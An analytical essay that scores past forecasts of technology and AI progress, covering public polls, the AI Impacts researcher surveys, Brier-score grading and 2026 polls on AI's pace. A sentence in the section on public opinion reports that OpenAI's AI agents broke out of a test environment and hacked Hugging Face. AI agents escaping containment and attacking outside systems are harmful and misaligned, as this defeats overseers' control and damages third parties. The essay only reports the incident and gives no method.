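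Harris also interviewed groups of 100 from Congress, large corporations, science editors and school superintendents. The Michigan Daily's report gives no separate results for them, so it doesn't show whether leaders expected more than the public did.

About 84% of his respondents thought it would be easy to assemble a file on them covering their credit, phone calls, buying habits and trips, a worry that later proved relevant. Most also looked forward to shopping, banking and getting news through two-way television sets. Like the experts who wrote about videotex a year earlier, they correctly anticipated the services but expected to use them on the wrong device.

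### A question that asked for a number

In early 1984, researchers at the University of Texas surveyed 1,076 Texans by telephone (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987, *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies*). Interviewers described a cable service that let people look up information, vote, shop and bank at home. They then asked what percentage of "people like yourself" would eventually get such services if they were available locally, and what percentage of Texans overall.

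The least educated respondents predicted that 61% of Texans would, and people with more education gave lower figures. Respondents under 55 expected other Texans to be keener than people like themselves, which could mean they had absorbed the publicity about an information age without feeling much drawn to it. College graduates expected no such difference.

Interactive cable of this kind never became common, so the graduates' lower forecasts were closer. But most Americans did eventually shop and look things up from home over the internet, so the less educated respondents did better if the forecasts are judged by the services rather than by cable. Because the question was worded "eventually", with no deadline, a high forecast could not be proved wrong.

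### Pocket phones and going online

Companies usually wanted to know what they could sell. AT&T (1991) announced in January that more than half of American households would be interested in a personal communications service, a very small wireless telephone usable almost anywhere. The estimate assumed that such services were already widely available. It doesn't show that half the country expected mobile phones to become common, because a household could be interested and still expect the phones to remain too expensive for decades.

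In May and June 1995, the Times Mirror Center, which later became the Pew Research Center, surveyed 3,603 adults and an extra sample of online users about the internet. Its *Technology in the American Household* (1995) reported that the number of Americans going online had more than doubled in a year, but that few saw it as essential. Fewer than a third of users said they would miss their online service "a lot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many On-Line Users Not All That Hooked on Cyberspace* (1995).

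These answers describe the internet of 1995 and would have been misleading as a forecast. About 14% of adults went online that June, and 51% did by the spring of 1999. Respondents could only say whether they would miss the services they already had, when there was little to buy online and few friends to write to there.

The survey also did not use a strictly random sample. According to the Times Mirror Center's *Technology and On-Line Use 1995 Topline* (1995), interviewers asked for the youngest man at home and, if no man was home, the oldest woman. This helps include young men, who are hard to reach by telephone.

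### Forecasts for 2025 and 2050

Two polls at the end of the 1990s included long lists of forecast questions. Gallup and USA Today interviewed 1,055 adults about the year 2025, on 30 September and 1 October 1998 according to KGUN 9, an Arizona television station. The following spring, Pew asked 1,546 adults whether each of a list of events would definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not happen in the next 50 years. Pew put many of these questions to only half the sample.

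The Gallup results in the table come from Evans and Saad's *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*, except the one on gay marriage, which comes from KGUN 9. The Pew Research Center results come from its *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999) and combine "definitely" and "probably" answers.

| Development | Expected by 2025 (Gallup 1998) | Happened by 2025? | Expected within 50 years (Pew 1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
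| Deadly new disease | 76% | Yes | not asked |
| Gay marriage commonplace | 74% | Yes | not asked |
| Black president | 69% | Yes | 76% |
| Woman president | 66% | No | 80% |
| People routinely live to 100 | 61% | No | not asked |
| Cure for AIDS | 60% | No | 79% |
| Cure for cancer | 59% | No | 81% |
| Online shopping replaces stores | 56% | No | not asked |
| Mass transport largely replaces cars | 38% | No | not asked |
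| Most people self-employed | 34% | No | not asked |
| Space travel for ordinary people | 29% | No | 57% |
| Contact with aliens | 26% | No | 27% |

The majority was right about seven of the twelve items. Answering no to everything would have got nine right, though that partly reflects which items Gallup chose. In all five mistakes, most people expected a change that didn't come. They did well on social acceptance and badly on medical breakthroughs. Also, 57% expected crime to get worse by 2025, but it fell.

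The shopping result seems similar to Harris's result on computers. In 1998 about a quarter of American households used the internet at home, yet more than half of the public expected online shopping to replace physical stores. Online shopping grew enormously, but Americans still bought most goods in stores in 2025. The public was also asked about remote work, and 52% expected it to become widespread. Whether that came true depends on how much counts as widespread. Nearly 8 in 10 expected Americans to have less personal privacy, according to CNN's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here's what they got right* (2025). That seems right, though there is no standard measure of privacy to confirm it.

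The two columns of percentages suggest that respondents paid some attention to the deadline. Nearly twice as many expected ordinary people to travel in space within 50 years as expected it by 2025, while the share expecting contact with aliens hardly changed. Polls with different answer scales can't be compared exactly, but a single poll that asked about several dates could show how fast people expected a change to come.

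Most of Pew's forecasts aren't due until 2049. Before then, these events can be confirmed but not ruled out, so an early count of settled forecasts will include only those that people who said yes got right. Early graders can also be careless. Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* pairs the 64% who predicted a terrorist attack with the attacks of September 2001, but Pew had asked about an attack with biological or chemical weapons. Axios also misstates the deadline for the cancer cure as 2025.

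Pew asked about 25 forecasts, including asteroid strikes, married priests and the return of Jesus Christ, which 44% expected. None was about computers or the internet, although half the respondents were already online.

Pew Research Center's *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role* (1999) reports a survey that asked people to choose between two statements about growing reliance on technology. The first, that it was good because it made life easier, was chosen by 55%, and the second, that it was bad because people would become too dependent and life too complicated, by 39%. Agreement with the first statement ranged from 46% among people with household incomes of $20,000 or less to 73% among those with $75,000 or more.

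Both statements presuppose growing reliance, so the split doesn't show how many people expected it. A respondent who foresaw the smartphone in detail could have chosen either statement, and might have agreed both that life would become easier and that people would become too dependent.

### Talking computers and machine-made art

In April 2010, Pew polled people about 2050 again, this time asking about computers. Pew Research Center's *Life in 2050* (2010) reports that 81% expected computers to be able to converse like humans by then. Chatbots arguably reached that point within about fifteen years. Most respondents therefore thought this capability likely well before ChatGPT, but the 2050 deadline makes it impossible to tell whether any of them expected it in the 2020s. Majorities also expected paper newspapers (64%) and paper money (63%) to disappear.

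In 2014 the public was more evenly divided about creative work. Government Technology's *Does America Want a Technology Revolution?* reported on a Pew poll in which 51% expected that within 50 years computers would make art that people couldn't tell from human work. Whether that has already happened depends on the kind of art and who is judging.

### What the answers can bear

Survey questions that ask whether something will happen by a deadline give a rough measure of how obvious it was beforehand. In 1999, 76% of respondents thought there would be a Black president within 50 years, counting "probably" as more likely than not. Only 17% said "definitely", so the measure would be far lower if it counted only people who were nearly certain.

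Attitude questions can't be converted this way, and their answers depend more on wording than answers about facts or behaviour do, according to *Public Attitudes About S&T in General*, a chapter of the US government's science indicators. For example, KTVZ, a television station in Oregon, reported that in 2003 support for a new programme to send astronauts to the moon was 22 points lower when the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars".

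Many people also form an opinion only when an interviewer asks for one. In 1999 just 2% said they didn't know whether a crewed spacecraft would land on Mars within 50 years, and it is hard to believe the other 98% had all thought about it beforehand. This is easier to see when questions take more effort to answer. When the Texas researchers asked for percentages, half of the respondents over 55 left out at least one of the two predictions. When Pew Research Center (2014) asked people what futuristic invention they would like to own, without offering a list, 28% weren't sure.

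The Texas answers were also hard to reconcile. Less educated people were more likely to agree that only a small percentage could afford the new devices, yet they predicted the highest adoption of interactive cable. They may have imagined that cable would be cheap, or they may have answered each question without considering their other answers.

Asking whether something will happen "in your lifetime" produces unusable answers even when people think hard, because each respondent has a different and unknown deadline. A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old who both expect an event in thirty years will probably give opposite answers.

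Like the RAND panels, the public could judge only changes that somebody had thought of. Gallup could ask about online shopping in 1998 because it existed. Low scores for named inventions show that people doubted them, but we can't tell from the silence about social media in 1998 whether people would have thought it likely if someone had described it.

### Rewriting a question from 1982

The Yankelovich question about home computers came close to measuring obviousness. It lacked a date, a clear standard for "commonplace" and any way to express doubt. A pollster could have fixed all three by asking:

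> What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that more than half of American households will have a personal computer in 1990? In 1995? In 2000?

The interviewer would accept "don't know" as an answer, then ask whether the person had thought about the matter before. The pollster would also say in advance that Census Bureau figures would decide the result. The answer to the first two questions turned out to be no, and the answer to the third was yes by one percentage point.

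If 600 of the 1,019 registered voters had given the change at least a 50% chance of happening by 2000, the obviousness of the change by that date would have been 59% among registered voters, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The same answers would also give the obviousness at a threshold of 80%, or among only those who had thought about computers before.

Asking about three dates would separate people who gave the same answer to the original question. An enthusiast might give chances of 90%, 95% and 99%, and a more cautious voter 5%, 20% and 55%. Both could have told Yankelovich that home computers would soon be commonplace. On the rewritten question, the enthusiast's Brier score would be (0.90² + 0.95² + 0.01²)/3 = 0.57, and the cautious voter's a much better (0.05² + 0.20² + 0.45²)/3 = 0.08.

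## Forecasts of AI progress by researchers and company staff, and how they scored

Surveys have asked AI researchers for both probabilities and dates since at least 2012, and the dates for some of their forecasts have now passed. The main series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts selects people for its surveys by where they have published, so nobody can volunteer. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In December 2024 it e-mailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of six conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts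 published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers had answered.

The best-known question concerns *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), defined as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another concerns *full automation of labor*, AI Impacts' term for the point when machines could take over every occupation. The table lists the years by which the combined forecasts gave each milestone a 50% chance.

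| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of HLMI hardly moved. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the forecast as about eight years shorter. The expected wait did fall from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time that had passed since 2016.

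The date then moved twelve years earlier in little more than a year. Researchers answered AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* between June and early August 2022, and the next survey in October 2023. ChatGPT came out in between. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical, but it drew on more conferences and journals, so a different mix of people may explain part of the jump. Still, a revision this large suggests surprise, because researchers who in the summer of 2022 already expected something like ChatGPT would have had little reason to change their dates when it appeared.

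Even after that revision, the combined forecast in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

### How the question changes the date

In 2016 AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. When it asked how long it would be until HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 40 years. When it asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%, although 50% would have been consistent with the first result.

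That discrepancy is bigger than it looks. If the chance of HLMI arriving is the same every year, a 30% chance within 40 years means about 0.9% a year, and the cumulative chance would take about 78 years to reach 50%. The wording of the question could thus nearly double the forecast.

Obviousness also depends on whether researchers gave years or probabilities. At a threshold of 50%, the obviousness of HLMI by 2056 was about half when they gave years, but less than half when they gave probabilities.

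Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, looked for the same effect in ten of the survey's questions about narrower tasks. Asking for a probability rather than a date produced later forecasts for five tasks, earlier forecasts for two and no difference for three. For example, the median date for a 50% chance of AI producing a song good enough to reach the American Top 40 was ten years away, but the median probability of this happening within ten years was 27.5%.

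The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labor is much larger and harder to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for full automation should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI, but it was 105 years later in the 2022 survey and 56 years later in the 2024 survey. According to Portfolio, the surveyors don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and formats may contribute.

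Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay, but it doesn't fit the question. The definition asks when machines "could be built" to do the work, not when employers would buy them. (Language models did most of the drafting of this review, and people checked and revised it.)

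Alexander's essay on the surveys, *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives a more convincing explanation. Many of these researchers had spent their careers on problems such as computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. They had to form an opinion on the spot, so small cues could change it a lot. The question about all occupations came after a list of particular jobs, which may have reminded people of work that seemed hard to automate.

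The method of combining answers also affects the forecast, though less. In 2016 the median respondent put full automation 100 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), while AI Impacts' combined forecast was 122 years. The combined date for high-level machine intelligence, 2061, was five years later than the median respondent's.

It is therefore misleading to quote any one of these dates as the year researchers expect human-level AI. Changes in the answers to the same question over time are more informative. Between 2022 and 2024, the HLMI date became earlier by 17 years and the date for all occupations by 66, so both questions show researchers coming to expect faster progress.

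### Grading 32 tasks

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing Python code and winning the World Series of Poker. Researchers estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore graded the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He counted a task as feasible only if an AI system had publicly done it. Because the definition of feasible gave labs an extra year, he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He scored each forecast at the highest probability (10%, 50% or 90%) whose median date had passed, or at 10% if none had. The median dates for beating the best StarCraft players were two years for a 10% chance, five for 50% and ten for 90%, so he scored that forecast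 as 50%. The dates for translating as well as a bilingual person were three, seven and fifteen years, so he scored that one as 10%.

His table contains enough information to reconstruct the Brier score.

| Chance assigned | Tasks | Achieved | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
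| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives an average of 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Using the unrounded dates, Levermore also estimated that researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then. He judged that ten were feasible, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to fifteen.

To test whether the researchers had the pace right, he lengthened and shortened the waits they forecast. The score worsened to 0.25 when he made every wait 1.2 times as long and to 0.27 at 1.5 times (his summary gives 0.26). Shortening the waits by the same factors gave 0.24 and 0.29. His rounding exaggerates these differences, because many tasks had a 10% date of exactly five years and even a small shift moved them across his cutoff. Drawing straight lines between the three dates instead of rounding still gives the original forecasts the best score,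 but by a small margin, at about 0.22 compared with 0.23 for the longest waits and 0.25 for the shortest.

Levermore thought the researchers had also done fairly well at predicting which kinds of AI would advance fastest. When he shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A harder comparison is to give every task the same 29% chance, which matches the researchers' expected total of about nine tasks out of 32. That would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers' 0.2125. They judged the total amount of progress well, but their opinions about particular tasks barely improved their score. By Levermore's account, AI advanced faster than they expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

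Alexander graded the same 32 tasks and agreed with Levermore on 31. They appear to differ on whether AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. Levermore marked this as not achieved, while Alexander dated it to 2023, the year the median respondent had named. They may not really disagree, because Levermore finished grading two months into 2023 and Alexander was writing later. Still, counting the essay as achieved worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, because Levermore had scored the forecast as only a 10% chance. Moving all 32 forecasts forward by a factor of 1.2 worsened the score by the same amount in Levermore's test.

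### Future dates for things already done

Alexander was very impressed by the 2016 forecasts until he looked at the 2022 survey, which asked about the same tasks in the same words. Respondents gave future dates for some tasks that AI had already done. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series in 2027. By Alexander's grading, AI could write simple Python programs and group unfamiliar objects by 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025.

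Perhaps the researchers assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about the past. But that wouldn't explain their forecasts for five more tasks that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT completed when it came out about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those tasks were between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected AI to manage the tasks was only weakly correlated with the order in which it did (0.1 to 0.2).

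Alexander suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the year. He calls this Platt's Law, after Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years away. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast dates would have stayed the same if their views about dates were stable, and moved six years later if they always named the same waiting time. The date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two.

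The 2016 answers also fit this suspicion. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median 50% date was exactly ten years away, which looks more like a round number for "fairly hard" than the result of 15 separate calculations. Some of the good score in 2023 may therefore be luck, because people who habitually say "five to ten years" will be accurate if they happen to be asked five to ten years before a burst of progress.

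In the respondents' defence, each received only a random selection of the questions, so fewer people judged each task than the total of 738 suggests. Some may have read the tasks more strictly than Alexander's judges did, and those judges knew about ChatGPT when they decided what counted as success. But strict reading can't easily explain all the errors, and some respondents probably didn't know what AI could already do. If so, part of the later surprise was about abilities AI already had when they were surveyed. Researchers can miss a foreseeable change because they haven't seen recent results from another branch of their field.

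### The tasks in 2026

By the middle of 2026, ten years after the first survey, 28 of the 32 tasks had passed the median date by which researchers gave them a 50% chance of being feasible. Straight lines drawn between the forecast dates, as before, imply that 18 or 19 tasks should have been feasible by then. Alexander had counted eleven in 2023, so the forecasts were accurate overall only if AI has since managed seven or eight more.

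There is a good case that AI has reached several of the milestones: reading a passage aloud in a voice that listeners can't tell from a person's, translating as well as a fluent amateur, and writing a song that could pass for one of Taylor Swift's. To count them, a grader would need a proper listening test or a comparison with human translators. The robotics milestones require assembling any Lego set or folding laundry as well as the best humans, and a promotional video of one good attempt wouldn't show that a robot can do either.

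The 2016 forecasts for AI in mathematics look far too slow. The median respondent expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066. By 2022 those dates had moved earlier, to 2027 and 2037, while most of the other forecast dates had moved later. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

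### Several groups, one question

The Olympiad result also settled a question that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs forecasting tournaments, had asked in 2022. The institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments) for probabilities on this and other questions about AI. When it compared their forecasts with results up to the summer of 2025, it found that both groups had expected slower progress than occurred.

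| Test of AI | Chance experts gave to the result | Chance superforecasters gave to the result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question alone, experts had a Brier score of (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and superforecasters had one of (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score. But the four questions all concern one fast-moving technology, so they are closer to one or two independent tests. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong.

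Superforecasters may find AI harder than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 questions, 56 of them about AI, on Metaculus, a forecasting competition website. The site's combined forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points on the AI questions and by 1.25 points overall. He describes the improvement on AI as only about half as big, though these figures put it at 70%. He cautions that Metaculus may just ask harder questions about AI.

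The institute has since set up a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month and compares their forecasts with the public's. Sarma and colleagues identify the main problem in this field as the small number of forecasts of advanced AI that can be checked yet. Regular questions with short deadlines should reduce this problem.

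Todd (October 2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies mostly expected it a little too soon. He estimated that when they predicted a development within six months, six to eighteen months would have been a better forecast.

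This ranking contradicts the common suspicion that people who sell AI exaggerate most and that skilled forecasters correct for it. But anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast, so the result would mean more if the same leaders also did well during a slow period. Todd also had his own forecasts at stake. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he now grades his own predictions for the end of 2026 as too slow.

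### Who answers

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object to any use of expert surveys as evidence about AGI. They argue that people disagree about AI's future mostly because they hold different beliefs about history and technological change, and that technical knowledge can't settle those differences. They distinguish sceptics from "transformationalists", who take it for granted that AI will transform society. Many transformationalists, they say, inherited their assumptions from the Singularity movement, which expected technological progress to accelerate until it outran human understanding. In their view, a survey of such people would record those assumptions and give them "an air of scientific credibility".

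Their example is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he relied on expert surveys to conclude that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century. Bostrom had helped run one of those surveys, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). It covered four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people asked replied. It defined HLMI less strictly than AI Impacts did, as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

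| Group | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

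Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the replies (115 of 170) came from conferences the surveyors had run. They add that people who think AGI is a meaningful subject are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

The table shows that the first of these problems mattered most for forecasts of what would follow HLMI. People at the AGI conferences put HLMI only ten years earlier than the most cited authors did, a modest difference for a forecast this uncertain. But they gave superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions) a 90% chance of following within thirty years, while the most cited authors gave it 50%. The overall figure of 75% reflects the large number of replies from the AGI conferences.

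Opinion could vary widely with the audience and the question. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 people answered a poll on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 19% said within 50 years, 41% said later, and 41% said never. Müller and Bostrom report that five years later, the median participant in a poll of 35 people at another conference gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

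AI Impacts invites everyone on its lists of authors, which avoids the problem of surveying its own guests, but people can still ignore the invitation. In a comment under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

Non-response could in principle distort the results enormously. If 10% of the people invited reply, and half of those expect HLMI by some date, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% (if nobody else agrees) to 95% (if everyone else does). Both extremes seem unlikely, but only evidence about the people who didn't reply can narrow the range. The surveyors looked for such evidence in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This suggests that respondents resembled the people invited in career and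 background, but researchers who are alike in those ways can still disagree about AI, and the check can't detect whether those who expected HLMI sooner were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that critics underrate the surveys' methods because of misunderstandings, and accepts that her terse write-up of the 2022 survey may have contributed.

The surveyors think their 2024 sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew on. This probably makes the survey's forecasts of AI progress slower. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, some at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others at universities. The academics were more sceptical of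 explosive growth than the company staff, which suggests that the shortage of company staff in the survey matters. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large the difference is among researchers in general, and company staff may have both better information about unreleased systems and more reason to believe in them.

Fisher and Severini also argue that a survey can make speculation look like knowledge, a problem that would remain even if everyone replied. The 56-year gap between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions supports their argument. But the scores for the 32 tasks suggest that it doesn't apply to every forecast, because those researchers were about right on how much AI would achieve in six years. Nobody can yet say whether forecasts for 2042 or 2098 will be as accurate. Skeptics' forecasts aren't necessarily better. Theodore Modis, a critic of the Singularity idea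 whom Fisher and Severini mention, fitted an S-curve to early internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%.

### Too slow and too fast in 2026

In 2016 AI Impacts also asked about the *intelligence explosion*, the idea that AI will make progress far faster by speeding up AI research. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 29% of respondents thought the argument for it was likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even, and 50% thought it unlikely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites two later forecasts with more precise probabilities. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance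 that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast has a probability and a deadline, which most company leaders' remarks about handheld computers in the 1990s lacked.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the effect of AI on progress "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, even though they belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that many people considered far too fast. They calculated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had until then given a 50% chance that AI would fully replace human AI researchers before 2029. They all now think this will probably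 happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff were also surprised. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

In the same month, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argued that *AI 2027* had forecast progress that was too fast. METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the system completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Naam compared forecasts of this measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension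 of METR's trend implied. He thinks the forecasts were wrong because tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while most real work is messier.

Both criticisms of *AI 2027* could be right, since one is about how quickly AI companies improve their systems and the other is about how much unsupervised work those systems can do. The speed of improvement is harder to determine. METR's estimate relies on scores from well-specified tests and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company then removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A speed-up of 1.3 times would match the top of Greenblatt's forecast, but a speed-up of 3 times would make it badly wrong, and outsiders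 can't check which is closer.

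## What experts, technology workers and the public say about the pace and social effects of AI

Pollsters have often asked the public about the pace of AI, usually whether it is too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. The centre interviewed 2,140 American adults from a probability sample between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The table compares the poll's results with two earlier readings. The AP-NORC figure for "about right" comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

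| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov | May–June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The first row is from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, and the second from YouGov (2026).

The share who said "too fast" barely moved in seven months, despite plenty of alarming news. In July, for example, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The polls aren't strictly comparable, because almost everyone in the September AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds, compared with 84% in February. Among people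 who picked one, 75% said "too fast" in February (63/84) and 65% in September (64/99). That may be a real fall, but people without a firm view may also have chosen "about right" in September because they had no easy way to say they were unsure. Wording also matters, since 71% said "too fast" when YouGov asked a similar question only three weeks before its poll in the table.

Party differences were much larger in the autumn. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, compared with 71% and 66% in the YouGov poll. Some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI down, though the two organisations also recruit their respondents differently.

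The results by age seem to conflict. Pointer gives 70% for adults under 30 in the AP-NORC poll and 60% for those aged 60 or older, so younger adults seem more worried. But YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely than older people to call the pace about right (28% versus 18%). Both could be true if people in their thirties and early forties are the least worried.

### What "too fast" means

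People who say AI is developing too fast are comparing how fast they think it is moving with how fast they would like it to move. The 64% who say this can therefore include people with opposite expectations, such as a teacher who thinks chatbots hardly improve from year to year but whose school still can't keep up, and an engineer who expects AI to replace most AI researchers by 2028.

People can also expect rapid progress without objecting to it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, told the Los Angeles Times that AI "progresses fast on its own" and would keep progressing, but added that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

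The YouGov poll gives some indirect evidence that the answers mix these things. Besides the 65% who said AI was advancing too quickly, 43% said it was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents said both, and the true overlap is probably much larger. This shows that people can think AI is moving too fast without being impressed by it, though a low opinion of what AI can do now is not quite the same as expecting slow progress.

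Pointer reworded the AP-NORC result for younger and older adults as a belief that AI "should be slowed". That is a natural reading of "too fast", though someone could think the pace is excessive and still oppose a slowdown because China might get ahead. Other pollsters asked about preferences directly. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that in July 2023, 72% of 1,001 people preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. YouGov conducted that poll for a think tank that favours caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters chose a careful approach to managing AI's risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. These questions are clearer than "too fast", but they also measure attitudes rather than obviousness.

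### Faster than expected

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 randomly selected adults and asked how the pace of AI development compared with what they had expected. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% said it was faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast.

People who said AI progress had been "faster" than they expected outnumbered those who said "not as fast" by six to one. If expectations had been right on average, the two groups should have been about the same size. The result also fits forecasts recorded in advance, in which the public underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did.

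But respondents had to remember what they once expected, and hindsight bias may have made some of the 38% forget that they were surprised. If a quarter of the people who were surprised now believe that they expected today's pace, and nobody makes the opposite mistake, then 0.51/0.75, or 68%, were really surprised. Nobody knows the true fraction, so this calculation shows only how much an ordinary memory error could matter.

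Worry may push the answers the other way, toward "faster". Women were more likely than men to say "faster" (56% against 45%) and to be very concerned about AI (44% against 32%). Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to give each answer. Surprise may make people worry, or worried people may choose "faster than expected" because it sounds like a complaint, but the poll can't show which.

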